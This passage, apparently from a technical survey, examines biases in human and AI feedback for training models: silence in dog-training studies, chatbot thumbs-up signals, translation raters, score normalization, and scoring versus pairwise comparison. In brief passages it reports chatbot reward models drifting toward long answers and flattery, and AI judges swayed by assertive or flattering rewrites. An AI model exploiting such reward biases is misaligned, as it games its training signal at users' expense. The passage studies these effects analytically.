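The reward-focused group was large in large part because many volunteers came from dog-training forums, and dog trainers commonly reward good behavior and ignore bad behavior. When Loftin and colleagues repeated the task with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 86% of 519 sessions were balanced and only 11% were reward-focused. Replacing the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow made no clear difference, so people seem to bring the habit from outside the task.

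### What silence means

In the model that Loftin and colleagues propose, the rater first decides whether the move was correct, and gets this wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. A rater who thinks the move was correct stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ and otherwise presses reward. A rater who thinks it was incorrect stays silent with probability $\mu^-$ and otherwise presses punishment. The chances of silence are therefore

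$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^- \qquad P(\text{silence} \mid \text{incorrect}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

With an error rate of 0.1, a reward-focused rater has silence rates of $\mu^+ = 0.1$ and $\mu^- = 0.9$, and a punishment-focused rater has the reverse.

| Rater | Move | Reward | Punishment | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Correct | 81% | 1% | 18% |
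| Reward-focused | Incorrect | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| Punishment-focused | Correct | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| Punishment-focused | Incorrect | 1% | 81% | 18% |
| Equal mix of both | Correct | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Equal mix of both | Incorrect | 5% | 45% | 50% |

If a move was equally likely beforehand to be correct or incorrect, silence from a reward-focused rater makes the odds 82 to 18, or about 4.6 to 1, that it was incorrect, while silence from a punishment-focused rater gives the same odds that it was correct. Silence is useful evidence, but weaker than a button press. Under either strategy, a reward makes the odds 9 to 1 that the move was correct, and a punishment makes them 9 to 1 that it was incorrect.

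When the two kinds of rater are equally common, button presses keep their meaning, but silence, which makes up half of the responses, carries no information. Hiring more raters in the same proportions won't change this.

Real pools are rarely so evenly split. If all raters had these idealized rates, with both silence rates set to 0.1 for the balanced strategy, silence would favor "incorrect" by about 3 to 1 in the volunteers' sessions but by only 1.6 to 1 in the Mechanical Turk sessions. A learner that had learned to interpret silence in one pool would therefore misjudge it in the other.

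Turning the responses into numbers hides the problem. Suppose a reward counts as 1, a punishment as −1 and silence as 0. Reward-focused raters then give correct moves an average of 0.8 and incorrect moves an average of 0, while punishment-focused raters give correct moves 0 and incorrect moves −0.8. Both groups separate the moves equally well, but the second group's averages are 0.8 lower for both kinds of move. A regression can't distinguish this difference in when people respond from a difference in severity, and it can do the same harm.

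### Learning from silence

Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on this model. Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) works as follows:

1. For each rat position, start with a 25% probability that each of the four directions is the correct one.
2. Send the dog in the most probable direction and see how the rater responds.
3. Multiply each direction's probability by the chance of that response if that direction were correct.
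4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the dog runs left and a reward-focused rater stays silent. SABL multiplies the probability of left by 0.18 and that of each other direction by 0.82. After rescaling, left has a probability of 7% and the others have 31% each. If SABL wrongly assumed a punishment-focused rater, left would rise to 60%. If it assumed a balanced rater, with equal silence rates, the probabilities would not change.

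SABL has to know the silence rates in advance. I-SABL, where the "I" stands for "inferring", estimates them from the rater's history. It begins with a random guess about the correct directions and works out which silence rates would make the history likely under that guess. If most silences followed moves that the guess counts as wrong, for example, the rater is probably reward-focused. I-SABL then revises the guess by choosing, for each rat position, the direction with the highest value of

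$$\alpha\,(n^+ - n^-) + \beta\, n^0$$

where $n^+$, $n^-$ and $n^0$ are the numbers of rewards, punishments and silences that followed that direction. It repeats both steps until the guess stops changing.

The weight $\beta$ is negative for a reward-focused rater and positive for a punishment-focused one. If the history clearly indicated the reward-focused rates in the example, the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ would be 2.20 to −1.52, so three silences would count against a direction about as much as two punishments.

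The first user study compared SABL with two learners that averaged numerical rewards. SABL learned all 12 positions in 53% of sessions. The learner that ignored silence did so in 17%, and the one that counted silence as zero did so in 19%. However, SABL also ignored silence in this study, because it assumed a balanced strategy. It may have done better because it treated each button press as evidence about which move was correct. It may also have helped that SABL used only a person's last press after each move, while the numerical learners added up repeated presses.

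The second study is a better test of whether silence is useful, because it compared the two versions of SABL. I-SABL learned all 12 positions in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two were about equally fast at getting half or three-quarters of the positions right, and I-SABL did better only later. That fits the theory, since I-SABL needs some clear cases before it can infer what a rater's silence means. But only 26 of the 43 volunteers finished training a dog, and about three-quarters of the sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, which suits I-SABL.

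Tests with simulated raters show how much a wrong assumption can slow learning. The algorithms had to identify one of 192 possible behaviors in a grid world, using feedback from raters who followed the model exactly. The table gives the average number of steps this took.

| Algorithm | Balanced rater | Reward-focused rater | Punishment-focused rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABL with the correct strategy | 47 | 65 | 51 |
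| I-SABL | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| SABL assuming a balanced strategy | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| SABL assuming the opposite strategy | – | Usually failed | Usually failed |

Ignoring silence slows learning but is fairly safe, while misreading it is much worse. I-SABL assumes fixed silence rates, so it can also misread silence if a rater changes strategy. In the first user study, strategies differed between the first and second halves of about 15% of sessions, most often changing from reward-focused to balanced.

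Instructions can also change how people give feedback. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 people judged recorded moves in the game Pac-Man, staying silent 30% of the time on average. The researchers used the judgments to guide a learning program, which averaged 354 points on one board without human help and 413 with judgments collected under open-ended instructions. It averaged 410 when people had been told that Pac-Man would take silence as a sign that it could have done better, but only 371 when they had been told that silence would mean no mistake. With the last instruction, people were also told to press "correct" only if they were sure the move was the best one, which may be why their judgments were less useful.

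### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Chatbot users can also approve, disapprove or do nothing, so their silence is ambiguous for the same reason. But their strategies are much harder to work out. The dog's trainers were trying to teach, watched every move, and saw the same 12 situations repeatedly, whereas a chatbot user is usually trying to get something done and rarely sees the same answer twice.

Silence is also weak evidence if nearly everyone is silent. Suppose users respond to 3% of the answers they consider good and 1% of those they consider bad, again with an error rate of 0.1. Silence then favors "bad" by only 1.02 to 1.

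A bigger problem is that users respond to some kinds of answer more often than others. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta developed chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but did respond to the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up came to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, when flattery and goodbyes are common. The ratio of positive to negative feedback differed between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict feedback by recognizing the task without judging the answer.

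Suppose a clarifying question satisfies 80% of users, but only 1% of the satisfied ones press thumbs-up. A full answer satisfies 60%, and 5% of those press thumbs-up. The question then gets a thumbs-up 0.8% of the time and the answer 3% of the time. A reward model that treats silence as disapproval will rate the answer far higher, although it satisfied fewer users.

Meta's team used predicted thumbs-up only as an additional score when choosing which sampled answers to train on, rather than optimizing for it directly. The predictions correlated highly with their ordinary reward model's scores, so the button is informative, but a policy trained to maximize predicted thumbs-up could exploit these biases.

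Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to correct for missing feedback. Their method, ImplicitRM, assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act. One part of the model predicts whether a user likes an answer, and another predicts whether they would act. For each answer that nobody copied, the method estimates the probability that the user liked it anyway, and trains both parts on those estimates.

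They tested it by hiding some of the labels in three datasets of explicit ratings. The table shows the share of variation in the true labels that each model explained.

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.79 |

These are large improvements, but the missing feedback was simulated. Real logs make it hard to separate how many users like an answer from how inclined they are to act on it. If users copy an answer 3% of the time, perhaps 60% like it and 5% of those copy it, or perhaps 30% like it and 10% of those copy it. Both explanations fit the log, so the choice between them depends on the model's other assumptions. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates for the uncopied answers are already right. ImplicitRM also predicts the inclination to act from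 the prompt and answer alone, so it pools people who copy everything they like with people who never copy anything.

Users also give feedback in words during a conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes this feedback as useful for understanding users but noisy for training. For example, a complaint may result from a badly written prompt or a refusal, so it doesn't always reflect the quality of the answer.

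### What professional translators notice

Machine translation provides good evidence about what raters notice, because a leading evaluation method requires them to mark every error. Under this method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators also give each error a category and a severity. In the version from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), lower scores are better. A major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a hopelessly garbled segment (usually a sentence) 25.

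Because the penalties are fixed, raters don't decide how many points to deduct for a major mistranslation. They can still differ in which errors they notice and how they classify them.

In this study, six professionals marked English–German translations and six marked Chinese–English ones. Three raters judged each segment, and each English–German rater marked about 7,000 segments, divided evenly among the ten sources of translations. The table's category columns compare three of these raters with the average rater, whose value is 1.

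| Rater | Accuracy | Fluency | Style, terminology and other | Total points per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 2 | 0.68 | 1.27 | 1.23 | 1.79 |
| Rater 3 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 2.45 |
| Rater 6 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

Rater 3 is stricter than average in every category. Raters 2 and 6 are about equally strict overall, but accuracy errors account for 46% of Rater 2's points and 69% of Rater 6's.

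That is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose the average rater takes 2.0 points off one translation, all for accuracy, and 1.8 off another, all for style, and so slightly prefers the second. If the ratios in the table apply, Rater 6 takes off 2.0 and 1.1 points and also prefers the second, but Rater 2 takes off 1.4 and 2.2 and prefers the first.

Some of this may be a difference in labeling. Rater 2 often used the category "awkward style" and Rater 6 hardly ever did, so they may have noticed some of the same flaws but classified them differently. They also judged partly different documents, but this probably matters less because each judged thousands of segments.

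Professionals and crowd workers seem to look for different things too. One of the English–German translations was a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could. Crowd workers giving overall scores ranked it fifth of ten, behind two machine translations. Professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation, whether they gave overall scores or marked errors. The study's explanation is that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. Crowd workers may well agree with professionals that a good free translation is as good as a literal one, but fail to recognize a good free translation when they see it.

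### Missed errors

A rater may leave an error unmarked because they thought it unimportant or because they never saw it. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, investigated this by giving professional translators error marks to review. Some marks were the translator's own and some were a colleague's, but the translators did not know whose they were. The figures are percentages of the number of original marks.

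| Marks under review | Languages | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Chinese–English | 81% | 8% | 11% | 30% |
| Own | English–German | 83% | 6% | 10% | 41% |
| A colleague's | Chinese–English | 62% | 13% | 25% | 59% |
| A colleague's | English–German | 67% | 12% | 21% | 55% |

When translators reviewed their own error marks, they added three to four times as many as they deleted. They had left many errors unmarked because they missed them, not because they thought them unimportant. They deleted about twice as many marks when reviewing a colleague's as when reviewing their own, so there was also real disagreement.

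Reviewing the marks also made raters agree more. On English–German, two raters agreed about which of two translations was better, or that they were equal, 57% of the time after one pass and 66% of the time after both sets of marks had been reviewed. Most of the disagreement therefore remained.

Raters who review existing error marks differ in how readily they accept them, and those who trust whatever is already marked add little. In a test with planted false marks, the median English–German rater left 13.5% of them unchanged, but one rater left 78.8%.

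People may also react to an error without marking it. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) tested a method in which raters mark errors and then give an overall score. When researchers deliberately damaged translations, raters marked more errors in the damaged version than in the original in 54% of cases, but gave it a lower score in 86%. With MQM, where the score comes from the marks, the figures were 70% and 78%. So a rater who marks few errors hasn't necessarily overlooked the rest.

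### Does normalizing each rater help?

A common remedy is to rescale each rater's scores. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested this on nearly 140,000 MQM ratings in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They repeatedly drew small evaluations from the data and checked whether significant differences between translation systems in one evaluation had the same direction in another.

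They compared three kinds of normalization with leaving the scores alone:

- Mean normalization multiplies each rater's scores so that all raters have the same average.
- Z-score normalization subtracts the rater's average and divides by their standard deviation.
- Error normalization starts with equal averages and then gives more influence to raters who marked more errors, on the theory that professionals rarely mark false errors but often miss real ones.

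Z-scores worked best, but how much they helped depended on how translations were assigned to raters. If the same rater judged every system's translation of a document, the gain was mostly modest. Without this constraint, z-scores helped considerably, and mean normalization helped nearly as much. The constraint itself was very effective and roughly doubled stability for English–German. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend z-scores only weakly. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), a later study, follows them in using z-scores.

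Error normalization did little to improve stability in the unconstrained evaluations, even though the re-annotation study later supported its premise that professionals miss many errors. A rater may mark many errors because they are thorough or because they object to trivial things, and the count alone doesn't show which.

Normalization can also do harm, as Riley and colleagues note in their paper on re-annotation, citing Knowles (2021), *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*. Suppose one rater sees only a weak system's translations and takes off 4 points on average, while an equally strict rater sees only a strong system's and takes off 2. Subtracting each rater's average gives both systems an average score of zero, which erases a real difference in quality. A linked design guards against this by having raters share some items. Translation researchers call these items a calibration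 set, and *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (2024) uses one to study how raters vary.

Rescaling total scores does not correct for differences in which aspects raters notice. After z-scoring, Rater 2 would still prefer the translation with accuracy errors to the one with style errors. A separate correction for each error category could fix this. Dividing Rater 2's accuracy points by 0.68 and style points by 1.23 brings the two translations back to 2.0 and 1.8, the average rater's scores. This assumes that Rater 2 overlooks accuracy errors. The same correction would overrule a rater who notices them but thinks they matter less. It also requires a record of which errors each rater marked. Overall scores and pairwise comparisons don't include this record, so developers would first have to estimate how much weight each rater gives to each aspect.

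## Raters who score against a standard and raters who compare

The weight a rater gives each aspect can also depend on what they judge the output against. Some raters score an output against a standard, such as their idea of what a good answer to the prompt would contain. Others compare it with another output, such as one on the same screen or the last one they read.

A rater who uses a standard scores output $y$ at $v_j(y)$, regardless of any other output. A rater who compares judges two outputs together, and their preference $h_j(y, y')$ need not equal $v_j(y) - v_j(y')$ for any fixed set of scores $v_j$. A rater who compares can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or change their mind about A and B because C has appeared, while a rater who uses a standard would do either only by mistake.

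### The form on the screen does not settle it

Some raters who are shown two outputs judge each against a standard, as people might when giving absolute scores, while others compare the two. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked raters to explain their judgments, and one of their examples shows both approaches to the same pair. The prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, with strict rules on length and wording, and both answers broke the rules. One rater checked each answer against the rules, noted that neither had a blank, and picked the shorter one because the longer one gave away its solution. Another picked the longer one because the shorter one was boring in comparison.

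Raters who see one output at a time also compare it with earlier ones. One rater for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave the next texts lower subjectivity scores than they otherwise might have. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 crowd workers scored the sizes of the same five circles in different orders. They scored the two smallest circles lower the later they appeared, and the largest somewhat higher. Early on, workers probably kept the ends of the scale free for later circles that might be more extreme. A rater with few judgments may therefore seem to favor the middle of the scale (high centrality) only because they haven't yet seen the full range of outputs.

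Earlier items can shift a score in either direction. *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* describes a loudness experiment in which the sound just before pulled the next judgment toward itself, while sounds two to five places back pushed it away. A simple correction for contrast would have made some of those judgments worse.

### What a second output changes

Some qualities of an answer are easy to judge only by comparing it with another. A rater may not notice that an answer gives the wrong year for a treaty until the answer beside it gives a different year, but can recognize a friendly tone without a comparison. Raters who score answers separately may therefore give more weight to tone and less to accuracy than they would when comparing answers, even though their values are the same.

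Psychologists use the term "evaluability" for how easily people can judge an attribute without a comparison. According to *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, the attribute that needs a comparison is almost always a quantity, and people who judge options together take longer and rely less on feeling. The size of the effect varies. In *Choice Bracketing revisited*, a replication of a classic experiment, people who saw only one of two candidates rated them about half a standard deviation apart, while people who saw both rated them almost equally. In *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, the order reversed. People who saw two students selling candy toward a goal were more likely to buy from the one farther from it (5.90 against 4.73), but people who saw only one student were more likely to buy if that student was close to the goal (5.78 against 5.33).

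Asking for a score rather than a choice can also change which option a person favors. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a long shot at a large one, yet put a higher money value on the long shot. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* reports that this pattern persists when people can easily compare the bets while valuing them. So showing raters two outputs side by side may not make their scores agree with their choices.

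### Scores and comparisons of the same outputs

Bansal and colleagues measured the difference between scoring and comparing using language models from 2023. They had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answer varied instructions, then collected scores from 1 to 7 and comparisons that allowed ties. For 500 pairs of answers, 13 crowd workers gave the scores and 13 others made the comparisons, with four people per judgment. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 both scored and compared about 42,000 pairs.

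The researchers then turned the scores into verdicts, so that an output with a 5 beats one with a 4, and checked whether the comparisons gave the same verdict. For people, they combined the judgments of three raters. The verdicts differed for 59.4% of pairs with human raters and 58% with GPT-3.5. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.)

| Result for a pair | Human raters | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
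| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Scores tie, comparison has a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Scores have a winner, comparison ties | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreements involve a tie, which is a much weaker conflict than a reversal. A seven-point scale produces many ties, especially here, where about 80% of the scores were above 4. If the researchers rounded average scores to whole numbers, as they did when measuring agreement between raters, two outputs averaging 4.6 and 5.4 also counted as tied. Among pairs where both methods had a winner, they picked opposite winners 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. Those rates are still high, since coin flips would produce about 50%.

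It is less clear how much of this comes from the method of judging, because different people gave the scores and the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well a fourth person's comparison matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one of the two verdicts was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the table gives 63.1% agreement between human scores and human comparisons. Agreement was therefore about the same whether both the method and the raters changed or only the raters did. One person is noisier than a panel of three, so the method may still have had some effect, but ordinary disagreement between raters could account for most of the 59.4%.

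GPT-3.5 gave both the scores and the comparisons, so a change of rater can't explain its inconsistency. However, the researchers recorded a tie whenever its choice depended on which output came first, so many of its ties may reflect position bias. In a smaller test, GPT-4 was inconsistent on 50% of pairs.

The reversals tended to occur when the two responses had close scores. The average gap was 1.28 points when human scores and comparisons disagreed on the winner, and 1.58 when they agreed. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the choice between close responses depends on which aspect a rater happens to emphasize.

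The fill-in-the-blank example fits this explanation. Two of the three people who compared the answers chose the longer one. But those who scored the answers separately gave the longer one 2, 1 and 2 because it broke nearly every rule, while the shorter one got 4, 4 and 5. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which raters favor dense answers more when scoring and give accuracy more weight when comparing. The examples are therefore better evidence that emphasis can shift than that it shifts in a particular direction.

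In a further check, raters used the same seven-point scale but saw both outputs at once. Their side-by-side scores gave a different verdict from the separate scores on 58% of 500 pairs. This suggests that seeing the alternative matters, not just the form of the answer. The evidence would be more convincing with a baseline showing how often two rounds of separate scoring disagree.

### Each kind of feedback can favor its own models

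Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Raters then judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When raters compared the answers, a random Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. Answers selected by the reward model trained on scores won 39.2% of the time, and answers selected by the one trained on comparisons won 45.1%.

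When people scored the answers separately, the gain was 5 points with the reward model trained on scores and 4.3 points with the one trained on comparisons. With 553 instructions, that 0.7-point difference could easily be chance. The only clear result from the human evaluations is that training on comparisons helps when people compare answers.

When GPT-3.5 was the evaluator, each reward model did better under the form of judging it was trained on. In a test with a different base model, answers picked by the reward model trained on scores won 47.7% of the time when GPT-3.5 scored answers and 43.9% when it compared them. Answers picked by the reward model trained on comparisons won 42.0% and 47.3% of the time, respectively. The researchers also converted the scores into winners and losers and trained on them with the same logistic loss as the comparisons. The pattern remained, so it comes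 from the judgments rather than the choice between regression and Bradley-Terry. GPT-3.5 provided both the training data and the evaluations, so any consistent bias in how it scored or compared answers would have helped the matching reward model.

This advantage isn't universal. Wang and colleagues' regression reward model did slightly better than their Bradley-Terry models on RewardBench, which consists of comparisons. Still, a developer who trains on comparisons and evaluates only with comparisons could easily miss a distortion present in both the training and evaluation data.

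### AI judges that get distracted

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether style sways judges more when they compare answers than when they score them separately. The judges were four open models, two with 3 billion parameters and two with at least 70 billion. The researchers recorded which answer the judge preferred in each pair from a chatbot benchmark. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. Preferences flipped in about 35% of cases with comparison and 9% with separate scoring. The three styles had almost the same effect.

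A method that produces many ties will flip less. Tripathi and colleagues also built pairs in which both answers followed the same formatting instructions and differed only in style. Separate scores tied on 85–93% of these pairs, while direct comparisons tied on only 2–7%, even though the judges could declare a tie. Ties were correct here, but a judge that gave every answer the same score would have done just as well.

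A test with answers of different quality rules out that explanation. One answer in each pair followed all three formatting instructions, and the other broke one, two or three of them. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, the larger judges became much less accurate at comparing, especially when that answer broke only one or two instructions, but their separate scores remained about as accurate. The advantage of scoring separately may be smaller for other tasks, because a judge can check formatting without seeing an alternative but would find it harder to decide whether a poem deserves a 5 or a 6.

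The judges also showed signs of comparing answers with each other rather than applying a fixed standard. On another dataset, two Llama-3 models gave circular preferences in 8–11% of cases. Replacing a third answer changed which of the other two they preferred in 7–17% of cases, depending on the model and where the third answer appeared. Some of these inconsistencies could be noise, but a judge with a stable standard would show fewer of them.

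Comparisons can produce a winner even when scores barely differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On a ten-point scale, the average scores within a pair were only 0.19 points apart for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet on half of the pairs, the judges gave the same verdict in about 95% or more of comparisons. They may have detected real differences that scores averaging above 9 left no room to express, or they may have been reacting to style. Only a reaction to style would distort a reward model trained on their choices.

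In some tests, comparisons match human ratings better than separate scores do. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) presents a reward model for robots. Its pairwise judgments correlated with human ratings at 0.55, compared with 0.42 for its separate scores. Pairwise judgments also did better for all the other models tested. The human ratings were preference ratings, though, which may have favored the pairwise format.

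### Should developers always ask for comparisons?

The usual argument for comparisons starts from the idea that each rater turns quality into a score through some increasing function of their own. The function may be strict, lenient or uneven, but it never changes the order of two outputs that the same rater has judged. A comparison therefore removes every quirk of the scale, not just constant offsets, so developers should collect the order and forget the numbers. The argument needs three premises:

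- The same rater judges both outputs.
- The rater would put them in the same order whether scoring or comparing.
- When the scales are unknown, scores contain no useful information beyond the order.

The results on distraction are evidence against assuming that the order is always the same. If judging responses side by side makes a rater give more weight to an assertive tone, the comparison removes a difference in scale but introduces a difference in emphasis, which is more harmful.

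*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that scores can contain useful information even when nothing is known about the raters' scales. Suppose outputs A and B have true values $x_A$ and $x_B$, and two raters score with functions $f_1$ and $f_2$, which can be any increasing functions. A coin flip decides which rater scores which output. Neither rater sees both outputs, so a method based on rankings has no order to use and can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right.

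Always choosing the output with the higher score doesn't reliably improve on this. If one rater gives scores between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2, the higher score only identifies the more lenient rater. Wang and Shah show that no deterministic rule beats guessing in every case. Their rule is random. Given scores $y_A$ and $y_B$, it chooses the output with the higher score with probability

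$$\frac{1 + w(|y_A - y_B|)}{2}$$

and otherwise chooses the other one. Here $w$ is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to but not including 1, such as $w(d) = d/(1+d)$. The rule trusts a large gap more than a small one, and it is right more than half the time for all possible values and scoring functions.

To see why, suppose A is better. Its lead over B is $f_1(x_A) - f_2(x_B)$ under one assignment of raters and $f_2(x_A) - f_1(x_B)$ under the other. The two leads add up to

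$$\left[f_1(x_A) - f_1(x_B)\right] + \left[f_2(x_A) - f_2(x_B)\right] > 0$$

because each rater's function increases. So either A leads under both assignments, or it leads by more under one than it trails by under the other. Large gaps therefore point to the better output more often than small gaps do.

Suppose a lenient rater, who adds 2 points, and a strict rater, who subtracts 2, each score one of the earlier outputs worth 6 and 5. If the lenient rater gets the better output, the scores are 8 and 3, and the rule chooses correctly with probability (1 + 5/6)/2, or 92%. If the strict rater gets it, the scores are 4 and 7, and the probability is (1 − 3/4)/2, or 12.5%. The average over the two assignments is 52%.

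The gain is small and depends on random assignment. If developers always gave the better output to the strict rater, the rule would do far worse than guessing. The rule also wastes information when raters are well calibrated. In Wang and Shah's simulations, with values between 0 and 1, it was right a little over 60% of the time when both raters reported true values, while choosing the higher score would have been right every time. When one rater added a full point to every score, the rule was right about 55% of the time.

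The theorem extends to raters who compare pairs. If developers have too few comparisons to rank all the outputs, they can use scores to order neighboring outputs that the comparisons leave unordered. Wang and Shah prove that, if the true ranking is equally likely to be any order and pairs go to raters at random, this recovers the full ranking more often, on average, than any method that uses only the comparisons.

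Scores are not the better choice in general. Wang and Shah limit their case to careful work such as reviewing papers, and note that in quick crowd tasks, a person's scores may not even agree with their own rankings. Their result still shows that discarding scores loses information, which developers have to weigh against what they gain from comparisons. When raters score enough of the same outputs, a model of rater severity will also use the scores far more efficiently than a rule that assumes nothing about them.

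### Keeping both order and size

Comparisons also lose information about how much better one answer is, even when a single rater has a perfectly stable standard. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs about the same reward gap. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can always pick the best available language model from such data, because one model may fix the spelling and another the medical advice, and the comparisons don't show which fix matters more.

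Whitfill and Slocum suggest asking raters how much they would pay to replace one output with the other. Raters are still comparing two outputs, but the amount also indicates how strongly they prefer one. Some people name larger amounts for everything, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. Five raters answered for over 25,000 pairs and reportedly needed only 6–10% more time than for ordinary comparisons. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on the winners. Some advantage is unsurprising, since only the first model had learned from amounts. Raters never had to pay, so the amounts may not reflect how much they care.

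Another approach takes the order from people and the sizes from a model. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, proceed in two stages:

1. Fit a score for each item and a rationality parameter for each rater to all the comparisons, and keep only the resulting order of the items.
2. Take a predictive model's scores for the same items and change them as little as possible, in squared error, so that they follow this order.

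The second stage uses isotonic regression. Suppose the comparisons put four outputs in the order A, B, C, D from worst to best, and the model scores them 2, 5, 3 and 6. The scores for B and C are in the wrong order, so both become their average, 4, and the final scores are 2, 4, 4 and 6. Xie and colleagues prove that if the order from the comparisons is correct, any such change brings the scores as a whole closer to the truth.

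The researchers tested the method on a task where 300 people judged the number of dots in images, while a simple computer program counted dots in damaged copies. In one version of the test, the method reduced the program's mean squared error from 11.75 to 9.59. For every type of damage, correcting the program with people's comparisons worked better than correcting it with their numerical estimates. On a second task, judging how hard texts are to read, the error fell from 29.0 to about 8. But plain Bradley-Terry scores, without any predictive model, had an error of 7.8, so the method mainly made up for a poor model. As the researchers deliberately reversed more of the human judgments, the results got gradually worse up to about 400 reversals and then collapsed at around 500.

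A developer could use a reward model trained on absolute scores as the predictive model and then retrain it on the corrected scores. But the dots test is an easy case for comparisons because raters judge only one thing, while an answer has many aspects. If comparing leads raters to favor an assertive tone, the first stage will rank assertive answers higher and the second will train the reward model to do the same.

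### When the standard moves with the learner

A standard can also change as the model being trained improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had crowd workers teach a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through green cells. They told the workers that the dog was already bad, alright or good at this. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path.

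After every step, workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50. The dog behaved as described in the first two rounds, but in the third it always took the detour. The table shows the feedback on the first step of the third round, when the dog took the same action in all three groups.

| Dog's behavior in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
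| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to praise the detour when it was an improvement and to criticize it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the advantage function from reinforcement learning:

$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The advantage, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better an action is than what the learner usually does. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the value of following $\pi$ from the start. Suppose a dog can walk through green, which is worth 1, take a detour, worth 2, or take the shortest path, worth 3. The detour has an advantage of +1 if the dog usually walks through green and −1 if it usually takes the shortest path. A teacher who gives feedback by advantage will therefore praise the detour early in training and criticize it later, even though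 the teacher's values haven't changed.

The explanation does not fit perfectly, because workers gave clearly negative feedback to the dog that always takes the detour, even though the detour's advantage is zero for that dog. They may also have judged the dog against a fixed standard, since they knew the ideal path, or they may have lost patience after seeing the same mistake three times.

The advantage function also predicts that praise fades once the learner has adopted a good action, because the action is no longer better than what the learner usually does. An algorithm that assumes feedback has a fixed meaning, such as Loftin and colleagues' SABL, could then rate a correct action as less likely to be correct just because a reward-focused rater had stopped praising it. MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, an algorithm that treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage and uses it to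 adjust the policy directly. They used it to teach a small robot five behaviors.

Such feedback is harder for a reward model to learn from, because developers often pool judgments from several rounds of training. Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 7 and give a 4 to whatever is typical of the current chatbot. In the first round, typical answers are worth 3, so an answer worth 5 gets a 6. By a later round, typical answers are worth 6, so an answer worth 7 gets only a 5. A regression reward model trained on both rounds will learn to score the worse answer higher. Training raters to apply one model of preferences would help only if it also kept their standard fixed. Comparisons within a round would still rank that round's answers correctly, but developers need raters to judge old and new answers together to learn how the rounds compare.

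## Crowdsourcing models of rater reliability

Long before RLHF, companies paid many people to label images and search results, and they needed to know whose labels to trust. Researchers built models that estimate each rater's reliability from the labels alone. These models all assume that every item has a true label, which raters sometimes get wrong.

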